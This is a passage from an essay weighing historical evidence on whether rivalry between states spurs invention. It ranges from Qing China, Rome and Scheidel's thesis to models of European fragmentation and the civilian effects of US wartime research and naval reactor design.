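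Even taken at face value, the letter doesn't reject trade. Qianlong notes that Europeans had traded at Canton for many years and says he allowed it because they could not do without Chinese tea, silk and porcelain.

Harrison (2017), in *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III*, argues that the emperor saw the embassy mainly as a security threat. Macartney wanted a permanent ambassador in Beijing, lower taxes, access to more ports, an island near the port of Ningbo and a base near Canton. The emperor rejected these demands one by one in his reply, and the famous passage comes from its introduction. He took Britain too seriously to have been simply ignorant of the world. After rejecting the demands, he warned the governors of coastal provinces that England was "stronger and fiercer" than other Western countries and might cause trouble. He told them to strengthen their defences, and told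 customs officials not to raise duties on British merchants even slightly, in case it gave Britain an excuse to attack.

Harrison also explains how the letter came to stand for Chinese complacency. Few people knew of it before 1914, when two British writers included it in a popular history. After the revolution of 1911, the letter suited Chinese scholars who wanted to discredit the fallen dynasty. The editors who published the first archive documents on the embassy in the 1920s chose papers about ceremony and left out those about the military response. A collection of more than 600 documents, published in 1996, gives a very different impression.

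Joanna Waley-Cohen's *China and Western Technology in the Late Eighteenth Century* (1993) had already shown that the emperor's disdain was partly feigned. Missionaries at his court built clocks, fountains and hydraulic machines, made maps and taught Chinese craftsmen to engrave copper. In 1773 he questioned one of them about Western science, navigation and warfare. Twenty years later he asked detailed technical questions about Macartney's model of a British warship with 110 guns. *China and the World History of Science* adds that his court was less impressed by the British astronomical instruments because it doubted they were original.

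Others shared the emperor's interest. A Chinese collection of biographies from 1799 summarised the work of almost 300 astronomers and mathematicians, 37 of them Westerners.

Waley-Cohen argues that Qianlong had political reasons to hide his interest. The Qing rulers were Manchus who had conquered China, and admitting they needed foreign help might have made them look weak to their Chinese subjects. By declaring self-sufficiency, he also warned foreigners who wanted to change the terms of trade.

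This evidence refutes the claim that the Qing court had no interest in Western technology, but it doesn't show that China was adopting the technology widely. The court banned the private circulation of military information because rebels might use it, and Chinese gunners in the Opium War were still using cannon designs from the 1680s or earlier. A ruler who was interested in an invention could still keep it from almost everyone else. This was harder in Europe, because a neighbouring state might let people use it.

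Diamond's claim that one emperor "abolished clocks over China" is also hard to accept as a description of lasting policy, because Qianlong had a huge collection of European clocks. But a palace collection does much less for an economy than selling clocks to ordinary buyers.

### Coal, colonies and the market for ideas

Some historians do not treat political fragmentation as the main cause of Europe's lead. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China, especially the Yangzi delta, were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the second half of the eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. Britain escaped the shortage because it had coal close to its centres of industry and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. Pomeranz estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain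 imported in 1830 with wool would have taken over 23 million acres of pasture, which is more than all of Britain's farmland.

Rivalry doesn't explain coal deposits, but it does help explain colonies, because European states competed to seize them. In Pomeranz's explanation, the colonies' value came mainly from land taken from Indigenous peoples and the labour of enslaved Africans. If Pomeranz is right, rivalry helped Britain industrialise largely by transferring resources to it, and much of the benefit counted above was a loss to other people.

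Colonies can't be the whole explanation, because Spain and Portugal had enormous American empires and did not industrialise first. Cheap cotton also doesn't explain who invented the machines to spin it. The historian Peer Vries takes Pomeranz's side of the debate seriously, but *Peer Vries, the Great Divergence, and the California School* reports his conclusion that Britain was already much more dynamic than China in technology and science by the eighteenth century.

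Mokyr's explanation is closer to Diamond's. He had earlier pointed out that inventors could escape to a rival state. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he also argues that Europe had a competitive market for ideas, in which scholars tried to persuade each other and rulers competed to employ the best of them. Although Europe was politically divided, its scholars formed a single community that wrote in shared languages, exchanged letters and read the same printed books, so a discovery in a small state could reach readers across the continent.

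Mokyr thinks division would not have been enough, because small states with no contact with one another would each have had too few readers and researchers. China had a large reading public too, but the examinations for government posts rewarded mastery of approved classical texts, which gave ambitious people less reason to challenge them.

This explains more than the number of courts does, and it fits the history of navigation well, since Europe's sailors benefited both from rival patrons and from knowledge that crossed borders despite the rivalry. It is also harder to test, because historians can count states but have no comparable measure of how freely ideas moved. Mokyr relies heavily on the careers of famous thinkers. Testing whether divided regions produced more inventions requires evidence from many places and periods.

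### Who paid for exploration

The people harmed most by the voyages had no say in them. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that the negotiators did not consider local populations or their borders. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 vary widely, but it fell drastically over the next century and a half, perhaps by as much as 90 per cent. Diseases from Europe and Africa caused most of the deaths, and conquest, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse.

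Rivalry caused only some of this. Any lasting contact would have brought the diseases, so rivalry mainly affected when those deaths occurred. Its role is clearer where Europeans used violence to keep competitors out. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, to stop the islanders from selling to the English and others. Its forces killed, starved, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants.

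A single powerful court could be brutal too. The Ming invasion of Vietnam began a year after Zheng He first sailed, and Wade cites an official Chinese claim that seven million Vietnamese died in the first campaign. That number is surely exaggerated, but the court was willing to boast of it. The Chinese also took 7,600 captured tradesmen and artisans to their capital, and held Vietnam until a revolt drove them out in 1428.

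The Atlantic slave trade shows how having many decision-makers can prolong a harm. Because Europe was divided, no ruler could end the trade alone, just as none could end exploration alone. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, European and American ships took about 12.5 million enslaved Africans on board, and nearly two million of them died during the crossing. Britain, by then the largest carrier, banned its subjects from the trade in 1807. Ships from other countries, chiefly Portugal, Brazil and Spain, took about three million more before the trade ended in the 1860s.

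## Rome, and whether divided regions innovate more than empires

Rome can help separate the effects of rivalry from those of empire, because it experienced both. For centuries it was one of many competing states. By 30 BCE it controlled the whole Mediterranean coast, and its only neighbour of comparable strength was the Parthian empire in the east, which a Persian dynasty later took over. The western half of the Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century CE, and no state has reunited its territory since. If rivalry drives technology, the Romans should have been more inventive while they had many rivals than after they dominated the Mediterranean, and Europeans should have been more inventive still after the empire fell.

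### A fleet copied from the enemy

In 264 BCE Rome went to war over Sicily with Carthage, a North African state with the strongest navy in the western Mediterranean. Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote about a century later, says that Roman shipbuilders had never built quinqueremes, the large warships that Carthage used. Then a Carthaginian warship ran aground while attacking a Roman crossing to Sicily, and the Romans used it as the model for their fleet. While the shipbuilders worked, the crews learned to row on benches on land.

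The finished ships were hard to handle, so the Romans added a boarding bridge known as the crow. This 36-foot gangway swung around a pole on the bow and dropped onto an enemy deck, where an iron spike held it fast. Roman soldiers could then cross and fight much as they did on land. At the battle of Mylae in 260 BCE, the Carthaginians were so confident that they attacked without forming a line, and they lost 50 of their 130 ships.

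The Romans copied the ship, but the crow seems to have been new. Nobody knows who invented it, but according to von Danckelman (2025), some scholars credit Syracuse, a Greek city allied with Rome. No ancient writer mentions the crow in any battle after 256 BCE. It may have made ships more likely to sink in storms, or the Romans may have stopped needing it after they captured and copied a second, faster Carthaginian ship.

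Polybius probably exaggerates how little the Romans knew. Harris (2017), in *Rome at Sea*, treats much of the story as patriotic legend, because Rome had docks by 338 BCE and appointed officials to equip and repair a fleet in 311. The dates also weaken the story, since the Carthaginian ship ran aground in 264 and the Romans did not build their fleet until 261. Steinby suggests that Roman writers may have kept quiet about an earlier navy to avoid blame for starting the war. If Rome did have an earlier navy, the war led it to upgrade and expand that navy very quickly, which is still impressive but a smaller achievement than building one from scratch.

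Ancient writers also claimed that the Romans took most of their weapons from their enemies. Of these claims, Brusa (2023), in *Change and Evolution in the Roman Army through Roman and Greek Eyes*, finds only the Spanish origin of the Roman sword reasonably certain. Ancient writers gave the javelin three different foreign origins. Brusa suspects that the Romans boasted of learning from others because Greeks mocked them as barbarians with no military tradition of their own. Most ancient armies adapted to their enemies, and Brusa sees no good evidence that the Romans were unusually good at it.

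Rome's rise is therefore mainly evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption. Syracuse is a clearer example of invention under pressure. The historian Diodorus writes that its ruler Dionysius prepared for a war with Carthage in 399 BCE by offering high wages to craftsmen from Italy, Greece and even Carthaginian territory. By his account, they invented the catapult and built the first quinqueremes. If he is right, the ship Rome copied from Carthage was a type that Carthage's enemies had developed more than a century earlier. A group of rival states can be inventive even if most of them only copy, and the winner may be one of the copiers.

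The competition was also expensive. *Reassessing Polybius on Naval Power in the First Punic War* (Devereaux, 2016) includes a timeline with six rounds of Roman shipbuilding between 261 and 243 BCE. A storm in 255 destroyed all but 80 of 364 ships.

### Winning by numbers

Better technology doesn't seem to be the main reason Rome conquered its rivals. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, attributes its success to manpower. Rome gave citizenship to outsiders more freely than other city-states did, and its Italian allies supplied soldiers too. It could therefore lose battle after battle and raise another army. Koyama compares the share of the whole population that different states had under arms:

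| State | Year | Share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | 225 BCE | 5.3% |
| Roman Empire | 100 CE | 0.6% |
| France | 1695 | 2% |
| Qing China | 1700 | 0.5% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 8.5% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 4% |

By Koyama's rule of thumb, 5.3 per cent of the population is between a sixth and a fifth of all adult men. Sweden's army collapsed within a few years of reaching an even higher share, while Rome kept up its effort for centuries. Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE.

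Rivalry clearly pushed the Romans to improve, mostly at recruitment and alliance-building. This kind of rivalry can also end if one side keeps winning. Each victory left Rome with fewer competitors, until it had hegemony, meaning that it dominated its region and had no serious rival nearby. The share of its population serving in the army then fell to about a ninth of what it had been.

### Did technology stall under the empire?

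For most of the twentieth century, historians thought Greek and Roman technology had barely progressed. The historian Moses Finley gave the classic version of this view in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965). He listed a few inventions, such as the water-mill, concrete and glass-blowing, and thought they amounted to little for a great civilisation over about 1,500 years. In *The Ancient Economy*, he added that technical progress, growth and productivity were not important goals for most societies in history.

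Two ancient stories, possibly invented, seem to support him. In one, a man shows the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, and Tiberius has him killed in case it makes gold worthless. In the other, an engineer offers Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns, and the emperor rewards him but refuses to use it, to keep labourers in work. A Roman inventor had almost nowhere else to take a rejected idea, whereas Columbus could try another court. But the second inventor was still rewarded, and Flohr (2021), in *Innovation and invention*, takes the habit of presenting inventions to emperors as a sign that Roman society could reward innovation.

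In *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000), Kevin Greene used archaeological evidence to argue that the ancient world had made much more progress than Finley allowed. The water-mill is the best example. Historians used to believe that the Romans knew about water-mills but rarely built them, because most written references come from the Middle Ages. The Oxford Roman Economy Project credits Örjan Wikander with overturning this belief in 1984. Wikander pointed out that much of the surviving ancient literature is poetry, tragedy, narrative history and philosophy, whose writers had little reason to mention mills.

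Archaeologists have since found many other signs of progress. According to Flohr, Roman miners released large quantities of water to wash away soil and expose metal ores, and used wheels and screws to drain tunnels far below the water table. Builders used concrete that set under water to make harbours on coasts without natural shelter. At Barbegal in southern France, a complex of water-mills ground flour. But spinning and weaving did not change fundamentally, and most of the progress in farming came from organising known methods on a larger scale.

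Greene's side has largely won the argument about how much technology the Romans used. Finley's case is stronger on invention, because several of the most important techniques predated the empire. Engineers in the Greek kingdoms had developed the water-lifting machines that Roman miners used. Italian builders were using concrete by the second century BCE, and glass-blowing began in the Levant in the middle of the first century BCE.

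This timing roughly fits the idea that competing states are better at inventing and a large empire is better at spreading inventions. Glass-blowing reached most of the Roman world quickly, and roads, harbours and a huge urban market must have helped. But there is no sign that glass-blowers or the inventors of concrete were trying to outdo a foreign rival. Flohr thinks many of the innovations came from demand in growing cities, which an empire can provide as well as competing states can, and perhaps better.

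### Lead in Greenland's ice

Written sources and scattered finds are poor guides to how the Roman economy changed over time, so researchers also look for physical traces they can measure year by year. The best known is lead in the Greenland ice sheet. Ancient silver often came from ores that contained lead, and smelting them released lead into the air. Some of it fell with the snow on Greenland, which built up in layers that researchers can date.

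McConnell and colleagues (2018) used this ice to estimate European lead emissions between 1100 BCE and 800 CE. Emissions rose as Carthage and then Rome expanded mining in Spain, and they fluctuated with wars and political unrest under the Roman Republic. They peaked during the empire's first two centuries. After a plague in the second century CE and another in the third, emissions fell sharply and stayed low for more than 500 years.

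This is good evidence that mining and smelting did well under Roman peace, and that war often interrupted them. It is much weaker evidence about technology. Emissions depend on how much ore people smelt and how much lead escapes from each tonne. If smelters processed twice as much ore in furnaces that let half as much lead escape per tonne, the amount of lead in the ice would stay the same. Emissions could also rise without any improvement in technology, because a mine owner bought more slaves or found a richer deposit.

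Other physical evidence has similar problems. *Approaching the Roman Economy* notes that archaeologists can find shipwrecks only if the cargo was durable. When merchants switched from clay jars to barrels, trade could seem to shrink even if it was growing. Water-mills are more direct evidence of technology, but few survive, and Wilson (2014) warns that the sample is small.

### The benefits of Rome's absence

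In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argues that the most important precondition for modern economic growth was that no empire like Rome's ever returned to Europe. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, while no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. China also broke up after its Han dynasty fell in the third century, but later dynasties repeatedly reunited it.

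Scheidel argues that Rome's rise depended on conditions that no later European state enjoyed, including weak neighbours in the western Mediterranean and early control of the sea. He then examines seven occasions when a similar empire might have formed, from the eastern Roman attempt to recover the west in the sixth century to Napoleon's conquests. He concludes that no small, plausible change to events could have produced a lasting empire on any of these occasions.

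The third step is the one that matters for technology. Historians disagree about whether Europe's growth came mainly from science, colonies, parliaments or war, but Scheidel argues that all of these depended on Europe having no dominant empire. Overseas expansion, for example, made more sense for rulers who feared that a neighbour would get there first. The theory's breadth also makes it hard to test, because if evidence for almost any explanation of Europe's growth also supports Scheidel's, it is hard to say what would count against it.

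He uses the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman Empire that survived until 1453, to suggest how a surviving Rome would have behaved. In Koyama's summary, Byzantine rulers managed both the economy and the church, and the empire lacked western innovations such as independent towns, public debt and parliaments. But the Byzantines fought powerful foreign rivals for most of their history, so if their empire was less innovative than western Europe, a shortage of enemies can't be the reason. The comparison is better evidence that dividing power within a state encourages innovation than that rivalry between states does.

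### The thousand-year delay

The most obvious objection to Scheidel is that if division was so good for innovation, Europe should have benefited sooner. The western Roman empire ended in 476, and industrial growth began in Britain about 1,300 years later.

Scheidel treats division as necessary for the breakthrough but not enough to cause it quickly. In *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, a 2019 interview with Stanford News, he calls the path to modernity "long and tortuous". The first result of Rome's fall was weak government. Kings who could no longer tax their subjects effectively had to bargain with nobles, towns and the church, and this bargaining produced parliaments and other institutions that later proved useful. On this account, the breakthrough was delayed because these institutions took time to build.

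*Good Riddance to the Roman Empire*, a review in Reason, finds it implausible that a single process ran from the ninth century to the eighteenth. It suggests instead that political division helps innovation only when states have stable borders and governments strong enough to protect innovators from local opposition but too weak to suppress the innovators themselves. On this account, Europe developed such a system only after gunpowder transformed its warfare between about 1450 and 1650.

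This change makes the delay much easier to explain, but the theory becomes harder to test because many regions have had competing states, and only early modern Europe clearly had this kind of state system. Europe also had printing, Atlantic trade and a new experimental science at about the same time, so we can't tell from this one case which of them mattered most.

Other divided regions also weaken the case that division speeds progress. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, agrees with Scheidel that competition between states was decisive, but also lists Southeast Asia and southern India as regions where large empires did not keep returning. Neither industrialised first. Classical Greece and medieval Italy fit the theory better, since their city-states grew rich while competing with each other. But Koyama points out that small, rich states attracted larger aggressors and eventually could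 not afford to defend themselves. The most favourable arrangement may be several medium-sized states, which is a much narrower claim than that division is good for progress.

Some explanations of industrialisation give political division only a small role. Bret Devereaux argues, according to The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, that Britain industrialised by a very specific route. It had coal mines that needed pumping, which gave people a use for early steam engines, and a textile industry that was ready for steam power. Rome had neither, and dividing the empire would not have supplied them.

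Scheidel also considers whether Europe's later progress depended on Rome having existed as well as on its fall, though he admits that this is close to guesswork. The empire left behind a shared religion, a written language and a legal tradition, and Mokyr's market for ideas depended on scholars in different states being able to read each other's work. A Europe that had never been united might have been just as competitive but much worse at sharing what it learned.

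The delay also affects whether Rome's fall was a net benefit. The people who lost Roman peace and trade lived more than a thousand years before the people who gained from industry. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 1,000 years is worth about 1/21,000 of the same benefit today. Many philosophers would reject any discounting of later generations' welfare, and without discounting, modern growth could easily outweigh centuries of poverty. The answer depends mostly on whether to discount, but also on how much of modern growth the division of Europe caused. Koyama, who finds Scheidel fairly persuasive, concedes that nobody can yet say "how much it mattered".

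### Why Europe stayed divided

Several teams have tried to replace this kind of reasoning with models and data. Most of their work is about why Europe was divided and China united, rather than whether division produced more technology.

In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Ko, Koyama and Sng start from the fact that frontiers far from a state's capital are harder to defend. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe. A single empire could pool the country's resources and put its capital near that frontier. Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, and no capital could be close to all of them, so several states survived.

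The historical record broadly fits the model. China was more likely to be united when nomads attacked more often, and its capitals were usually in the north. Its people paid lower taxes than Europeans, and its population grew faster in peacetime but fell further in crises. War was more frequent in Europe, but the most destructive premodern wars were in China. None of these results measures inventions. In the model, a dangerous foreign rival made China a single empire, which complicates the popular contrast between competitive Europe and an unchallenged China.

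*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2020), by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng, tests Diamond's idea that mountains and coastlines kept Europe divided. Its model splits the map into small hexagons, each starting as an independent state. Neighbours sometimes fight, and the more productive side is more likely to win and absorb the other, but difficult terrain makes conquest harder. In repeated simulations, China usually becomes one state and Europe stays divided. Either the terrain or the location of good farmland alone is enough to produce this difference.

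Turchin is not convinced by the simulation because it unites China from the wrong place. Only 1 of its 49 centres of unification is near Xi'an in the north-west, historically the most common starting point. This is a serious objection to the model's account of how China was united, but the model could still be right that the region favoured an empire.

Turchin's own explanation emphasises nomadic horse archers from the steppe. They threatened farming societies, which formed larger states to resist them, and the nomads formed larger confederations in response. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated the spread of cavalry and other military technology from the steppe and the growth of states that fought with it. Their model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where large states arose across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. It tests how conflict affects the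 size of states, not the pace of innovation. If Turchin is right, intense rivalry can produce the empires that are supposed to hold back innovation.

### Counting inventions

Testing how political division affects technology requires counting inventions in united and divided periods. Turchin lists competitive and creative places, including classical Greece, medieval northern Italy and the Warring States of ancient China, but a list of successes leaves out divided regions that invented little.

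Yasheng Huang's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) uses a database of roughly 10,000 Chinese inventions, compiled mainly from Joseph Needham's history of Chinese science. It compares periods within China, so differences in geography and language matter much less than in a comparison with Europe. Huang finds that inventions per person peaked between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and reunification under the Sui in the late sixth century. China was divided for most of that time, and the rate declined after reunification.

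This is the most direct support for the idea that division helps, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the number of inventions per person depends on population figures, which are especially unreliable for divided periods. Chinese officials registered about 56 million people in 157 and only 16 million in 280. War and disease killed many of the missing people, but a large number had dropped out of the records. If a researcher's population estimate is half the true figure, the calculated rate of invention will be twice the true rate.

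Several things also changed at once when the Sui reunited China. Huang blames much of the later decline on the civil service examinations, which the Sui introduced. He argues that they drew talented people into government, and both he and Mokyr argue that they discouraged new ideas. While China was divided, Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thinkers had competed for influence. The data therefore can't separate the effects of military rivalry from those of freedom of thought or the chance to move to another ruler's territory. The Song dynasty (960–1279) might help to separate them, because it expanded the examinations while facing strong rivals in the north. Under the Song, movable type was invented and sailors began using the magnetic compass, which suggests that examinations alone did not stop invention.

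Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) took a much wider sample in *Rise of the war machines*, which follows military technology around the world over almost 10,000 years. They used Seshat, a database that records whether past societies had particular weapons, armour, fortifications and transport animals, to test what best predicted a society's later level of military technology.

World population, links between regions, and a few key advances such as ironworking and horse riding were all strong predictors of military technology. The population, territory and administrative sophistication of individual states made little difference. None of these factors directly measures rivalry. The importance of links between regions suggests that contact mattered, since a society can copy a weapon only after coming across it. War may still be why people copied weapons, but the study doesn't compare societies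 with many rivals to those with few.

The finding about size counts against the view that small competing states are naturally more inventive than large ones, but it doesn't refute it, because Seshat mostly records whether a society had a technology, not whether it invented it. If one of ten small states invents a better bow and the empire next door copies it within a few decades, both will then have the same score.

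## What defence research gave the civilian economy

Economists can trace where modern governments' defence money went and whether it helped anyone besides the armed forces, because those governments kept contracts, patents and factory reports. Ancient and medieval governments left few records of what they spent on new weapons or what the spending achieved.

Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether defence spending made contractors grow, because they, like NASA's contractors, might well have grown anyway. Researchers therefore look for changes in defence spending that were unrelated to how promising the recipients were.

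### Wartime contracts and later patents

Before the Second World War, the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to pay for research on weapons, and the following year the effort grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The office signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, mainly firms and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

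In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) examined what happened afterwards in the places where this research was done. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that came from OSRD-funded research. The share was 45.5 per cent for communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had its radar laboratory. They then compared the clusters' patenting from 1930 to 1970.

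By 1970 the most heavily supported clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without support. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the clusters that later received more support had not been growing any faster before 1940. The office also chose projects for their value in winning the war, with little thought to their commercial prospects. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a later war.

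The office closed after the war, but the gap between clusters kept widening. Gross and Sampat found that little of the growth came from the office's own contractors or from patents that cited its inventions. Most came from other firms, including new ones and some that moved in from elsewhere. The gap was also similar whether or not the government kept funding a lot of research in the cluster. The war seems to have brought together enough skilled people and laboratories to attract more.

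All of the effect came from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Some firms moved in from other places, so part of a cluster's gain came at the expense of other clusters. If a supported cluster gains 20 patents a year and this causes another to lose 10, the gap between them grows by 30 but the country gains only 10. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method measures the gap between clusters.

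To look for a national effect, they compared patenting in the United States with that in Britain and France. In the technologies that the office supported most, patenting rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in the other two countries. This suggests that the war did more than move inventors around the country, though it may also have moved them from one field to another. Radar made up only 0.2 per cent of American patents in the years before the war, but 6.6 per cent of the office's patents. After the war, American invention shifted toward electronics and communications.

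This is a much better record than that of Apollo, which brought little measurable gain in productivity. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a place can produce more patents without its factories becoming more efficient. The spending also differed, since the wartime office funded research on young technologies, while much of NASA's money went to established manufacturers to build equipment.

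### Learning on the aircraft lines

Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, and two prominent economists calculated that the United States didn't have the capacity to build them. In 1944 it built about twice that number. From early 1942, monthly production rose by a factor of about 3.5, while hours worked and factory space rose by a factor of only about 2.5.

Economists have long treated aircraft production as a classic case of learning by doing, because factories that had built more aircraft needed fewer hours for each new one. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that this was partly because more productive factories were given more aircraft to build. The factories with the most experience had often been more productive months earlier, which is probably why officials had sent them so many orders.

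Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. If generals decide that they need more bombers, orders rise at good and bad bomber factories alike. Demand for transport aircraft, for example, rose sharply when American forces began moving from island to island across the Pacific. Ilzetzki predicted the demand on each production line from the output of other factories making the same broad type of aircraft, and tested whether productivity rose with predicted demand. The data cover 61 factories and 204 combinations of factory and aircraft model.

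When demand rose by 1 per cent, productivity rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain in output per hour was about 60 per cent larger in factories that started the war with equipment in heavy use. These factories had little spare capacity, so they had to find better methods. They were more likely to replace custom building with assembly lines and gave more work to subcontractors. They also kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did elsewhere.

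This is strong evidence that urgent orders can make manufacturers more efficient, but it is less clear how much civilians gained. After a year, the estimates are too imprecise to show how long the improvement lasted. Aircraft makers had avoided assembly lines before the war because they were too expensive for small peacetime orders, so some of the savings probably ended with the wartime orders. Factories that had produced a lot under pressure also patented more in the following decade, which suggests that some of the benefit may have lasted longer.

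The study also doesn't show that the pressure has to come from an enemy. A peacetime government might get the same result by ordering far more of a product than factories could easily make, though it is hard to think of many that have tried this on such a scale.

### Does public money replace private research?

Government funding for research may only replace money that firms would have spent themselves. It may also lead them to spend more, for instance by paying for a laboratory that they can use for other projects. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested which effect is larger, using data on industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France.

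Moretti and colleagues also needed government funding that didn't depend on an industry's prospects. Defence budgets rise and fall mainly with wars and foreign policy, but the changes affect some industries much more than others. Suppose aerospace usually gets 40 per cent of a country's defence research money and textiles get 1 per cent. If the budget grows by $1 billion after a foreign crisis, the predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles, even if neither industry has become more promising. The researchers used these predicted changes to estimate how firms respond to the funding.

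"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that when government funding for research rose by 10 per cent, firms' own spending on research rose by roughly 5 per cent. If firms in an industry spend $400 million on research and the government adds $10 million to its existing $100 million, the firms would spend another $20 million. The extra spending paid for more research jobs, not just higher pay. Firms in the same industry abroad also did more research, and productivity grew slightly faster.

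Defence research therefore seems to add to private research in the industries that receive it. But Moretti and colleagues chose to study defence because its budget changes for reasons outside those industries, and their result doesn't show that a dollar spent on defence research does more good than one spent on health or energy research.

### Was the threat of war necessary?

The economist Vernon Ruttan made a much stronger claim in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). He concluded that aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites would each have been "substantially delayed" without military research and orders. Most of these are general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and build further inventions on.

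Ruttan (2008) argues that private firms invest too little in general-purpose technologies because the benefits take decades to appear and go mostly to others. He concludes that growth depends on public investment in these technologies, which he says has come mainly from the armed forces. He also asks whether governments would ever find the money without a major war or the threat of one, which the Center for Global Development calls the "more disturbing" of the book's questions.

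One objection is that a government could pay for the same research without having an enemy. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* notes that the economist Mariana Mazzucato used several of the same technologies to argue for public investment in general. A computer laboratory can do the same work whatever the government's reason for funding it, so if Mazzucato is right, rivalry was only one way of getting the money.

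Governments also fund research for reasons other than foreign rivalry. The United States funded agricultural research long before 1940, and it has spent heavily on medical research for decades. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments jointly fund, although the Web runs on the internet, and the US defence department funded the internet's forerunner.

American history after 1945 gives Ruttan some support. By the end of the war there was broad agreement that the government should keep funding university research, but politicians argued for five years before creating the National Science Foundation, and they gave it a small budget. Gross and Sampat show that the armed forces paid for most government-funded invention in the decades that followed. Congress could have spent the same money on civilian research, but the evidence suggests that it was much less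 willing to do so.

Even so, "substantially delayed" means only that military support brought Ruttan's six industries sooner, and nobody has reliably measured by how much. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, invented the transistor in 1947, so military orders probably did more to speed the spread of semiconductors than to bring about their invention. *Review article*, an assessment of Ruttan's book in the Economics of Peace and Security Journal, calls the research "too casual" to support its conclusions.

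Choosing six successful industries also leaves out military projects that failed. The United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling the project in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

### A submarine reactor on land

Nuclear power is the least convincing of the successes Ruttan cites, because military needs may have pushed the industry toward the wrong design. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. In the 1950s engineers were considering many combinations, including a gas coolant with a graphite moderator, and designs using heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator, now produce most of the world's nuclear electricity.

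Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces this dominance to the US Navy. Ordinary water is cheap and cools well, but it absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium and a fairly small core. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* points out that neither was a drawback in a submarine, because the armed forces already had enriched uranium and a compact reactor was a great advantage. A power station on land has much less need to save space.

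The US Navy's first nuclear submarine went to sea in January 1955. By then the United States was also competing to demonstrate a civilian reactor. The Soviet Union had connected a small one to its electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger gas-cooled station in 1956. The quickest way for the United States to respond was to adapt the navy's reactor technology. Its first full-scale civilian nuclear station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a reactor design originally developed for an aircraft carrier.

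Gas-cooled reactors still seemed likely to dominate in the early years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the American government offered European buyers loans and enriched fuel, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices, often at a loss, to establish the market. Cowan argues that by the time other designs were ready to compete, light water was too firmly established to displace.

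Early orders can have this effect because builders learn from each plant. Suppose the cost of the next plant falls by 10 per cent each time the number built to a given design doubles. Suppose also that the alternative is always 10 per cent cheaper than the navy's design when the same number of each has been built.

| Plant of that design | Cost with the navy's design | Cost with the alternative |
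|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 90 |
| 2nd | 90 | 81 |
| 4th | 81 | 73 |
| 8th | 73 | 66 |
| 16th | 66 | 59 |

If the government has already paid for eight plants of the navy's design, a power company can buy a ninth for about 72 or the first plant of an alternative design for 90. It will choose the navy's design, which makes the next one cheaper still. Companies would have to build more than eight plants of the alternative design before it became the cheaper choice, and about 26 before the savings covered the extra cost of the early ones. Together, the companies might gain from switching, but none wants to build the first plant.

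Actual nuclear costs did not follow this pattern, as American light-water plants became more expensive during the 1970s, partly because of new safety rules and long delays. Light water's early lead probably mattered at least as much for familiarity as for cost, since suppliers, regulators and engineers came to know that design much better than the rest.

It is also uncertain how much anyone lost by adopting light water. Cowan says that experts considered it inferior, but no other design has had the same money and experience behind it, so a fair comparison is impossible. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and had severe delays and cost overruns, though Canada's heavy-water reactors did better. Cowan argues more convincingly that military needs decided which design got the first chance than that a much better one was available.

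Technology chosen for military use sometimes suits civilians too. Armies needed penicillin and malaria drugs for the same reasons as everyone else, and the electronics in a radar set had many other uses. The reactor was a poorer fit because submarines and power stations have different requirements.

### What the weapons consumed

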